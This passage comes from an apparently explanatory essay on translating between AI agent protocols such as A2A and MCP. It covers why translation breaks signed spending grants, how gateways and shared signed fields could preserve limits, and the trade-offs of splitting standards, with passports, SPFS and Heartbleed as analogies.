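If AI models can read any format, incompatible standards may matter less than they did for Wi-Fi chips. Samuele Marro and Philip Torr of Oxford University make the fullest case for this in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2026). Companies have often kept their systems closed because connecting them was expensive and locked-in customers were profitable. An AI model can now match the fields of two formats and write the conversion program in minutes. If a service has no interface for programs, an agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of such tasks, the best success rate rose from about 9 per cent in 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, close to the human score of 78 per cent.

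Marro and Torr don't conclude that standards are unnecessary. They warn that a model may leave out an important field or match the wrong fields, corrupting data without anyone noticing. They want agent software to include adapters between A2A, MCP and later protocols. They also want agents to work under signed documents that list what they may do. Xing and colleagues likewise warn that meaning can change when a message crosses from one specialised domain to another.

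The argument for translating between standards is convincing for a search query or a restaurant booking, where the worst result is usually a wrong answer that somebody can correct. It is much weaker for safety constraints, because a translator has to change the text, which invalidates the signature showing that nobody has altered it.

### One signed order through a gateway

Suppose the Stuttgart machine builder wants sensors from a supplier in Suzhou. Its agent uses A2A, and the supplier's agent follows the Chinese series. The machine builder has signed a grant that lets its agent spend up to €5,000 by nine the next morning but requires a manager's approval above €2,000. A gateway company in Singapore translates between the two agents.

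To sign the original grant, *m*, the firm's software computes a short code from the exact text, *H*(*m*), and signs that code with the firm's private key. The supplier's software receives the translation, *m′*, and computes *H*(*m′*). The two codes don't match, so it rejects the signature. This happens even if the translation is perfect, because changing "5000 EUR" to "EUR 5,000" is enough to change the code.

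| Part of the order | After translation | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of sensors | Usually correct | The supplier repeats the order back for confirmation |
| The firm's signature | Invalid for the new text | The original travels along unchanged, or the firm signs the translation |
| €5,000 limit and expiry time | Readable, but without the firm's signature | The same |
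| Manager's approval above €2,000 | Lost if the other format has no field for it | The supplier refuses any condition its software can't read |
| Where to check for revocation | May lead to a list the supplier can't read | The gateway checks the list before passing on each order |

The gateway can fix this by vouching for the translation. It checks the firm's signature, signs the new text with its own key, and registers with an identity service that the supplier accepts. Its signature then attests to the contents as well as the point of entry, whereas the C grade an American telephone gateway gives a foreign call attests only to the point of entry. But the supplier now depends on the gateway's honesty and security. Anyone who stole the gateway's key could forge orders from every company it serves. Suppliers would want a contract that makes the gateway pay for such losses.

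The gateway could instead attach the original grant to the translated order unchanged. The supplier would need a small program to read the grant and a reason to accept the Stuttgart firm's key. The gateway could still get the sensors wrong, but it couldn't raise the limit. The firm could also sign the translation itself, if it had software that could check the amounts and dates.

A sensible gateway would use an AI model only for the descriptions and leave amounts, dates and conditions to ordinary software. If a model dropped the limit from one order in a thousand, an agent sending ten orders a second would send 36 orders an hour with no limit. Ordinary software makes mistakes too, but it repeats them, so tests are more likely to find them.

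### Three ways to connect the two sides

Countries could accept each other's trust anchors, agree on a small set of shared fields, or leave the work to gateways. Passports show that the first option can work between rivals. The issuing country signs the data on an electronic passport's chip. A border officer in Beijing can check an American passport with the American authority's public key, and an officer in New York can check a Chinese one the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, runs a directory through which countries, including China, Russia and the United States, share their certificates.

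Passport signatures work across borders because a valid one commits the receiving country to very little. It shows who issued the passport, but a border officer can still turn the traveller away. A directory of agent registrars could work the same way, letting each relying party accept an agent's identity and still refuse the agent. It would also avoid the need for a separate treaty between each pair of countries. But passport offices have much more experience checking people than any registrar has checking agents, and agents, unlike travellers, can copy themselves.

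| Arrangement | What the two sides must agree on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Which registrars' signatures to accept | A careless registrar can give a fraudster a valid identity |
| Common core | The exact form of a few signed fields | Anything outside those fields may still get lost |
| Bilateral gateways | Almost nothing between governments | Everyone depends on the gateway's key and honesty |

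A common core could be small. It might contain the operator's name and key, the limit, the expiry time, any approval condition, an address for checking revocation and an emergency contact. Both protocols would carry this block unchanged but could differ in everything else. As in AP2, the relying party would have to reject any condition its software couldn't interpret. This seems a better first goal than a single worldwide protocol, since China wouldn't have to give up its series and American companies wouldn't have to replace MCP or A2A.

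The core alone doesn't show whether the operator's key is genuine, so it needs a directory too. Gateways are the quickest to set up because companies can start them without waiting for governments. They could handle small orders in the meantime, as correspondent banks handle payments. Their owners might then oppose a common core because it would take away part of their business.

### When a split protects

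A separate network can limit another state's power. Russian banks cut off from Swift could still send each other messages through SPFS, so an American or European decision couldn't stop payments inside Russia. This helped ordinary Russians receive their wages, but it also helped their government withstand sanctions meant to end a war. A separate agent network would likewise keep a foreign government from halting a hospital's agents, but it would also let a fraudulent operator banned from one network keep working on the other.

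A separate network also offers no protection from whoever runs it. If China makes its identity codes mandatory, Chinese agents may depend less on American companies and more on registrars that answer to the Chinese government.

Splitting a standard makes it less likely that technical flaws expose every agent at once, but more likely that they expose some. Suppose a single standard serves all agents and has a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous flaw each year. If the agents are instead split equally between two independent standards, each with the same risk, the chance that all are vulnerable in the same year falls to 1 per cent, but the chance that at least half are vulnerable rises to 19 per cent. The average share of vulnerable agents stays at 10 per cent. Splitting is worthwhile if losing everything at once would be far more than twice as bad as losing half, which may well be true for payments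 or power stations. The benefit shrinks if both standards rely on the same underlying software, or if fewer experts test each one.

Much of this protection is available without a split. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 exposed about a sixth of the web's secure sites, which ran vulnerable versions of a program called OpenSSL. Sites that used other programs to implement the same encryption standard were unaffected. Independently written implementations of A2A or MCP would limit the reach of a programming error in the same way, but they wouldn't help against a flaw in the specification itself.

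A standard can also leave room for different ciphers. A specification published in the IETF's document series in 2021 made SM4, the once-secret cipher from the WAPI dispute, an option for encrypting web connections. A Chinese bank can use SM4 where its government requires it, while the rest of the web uses other ciphers with the same basic protocol. Agent standards could likewise allow different signature methods and registrars, so that each side could replace a part it distrusted without cutting itself off from the other.
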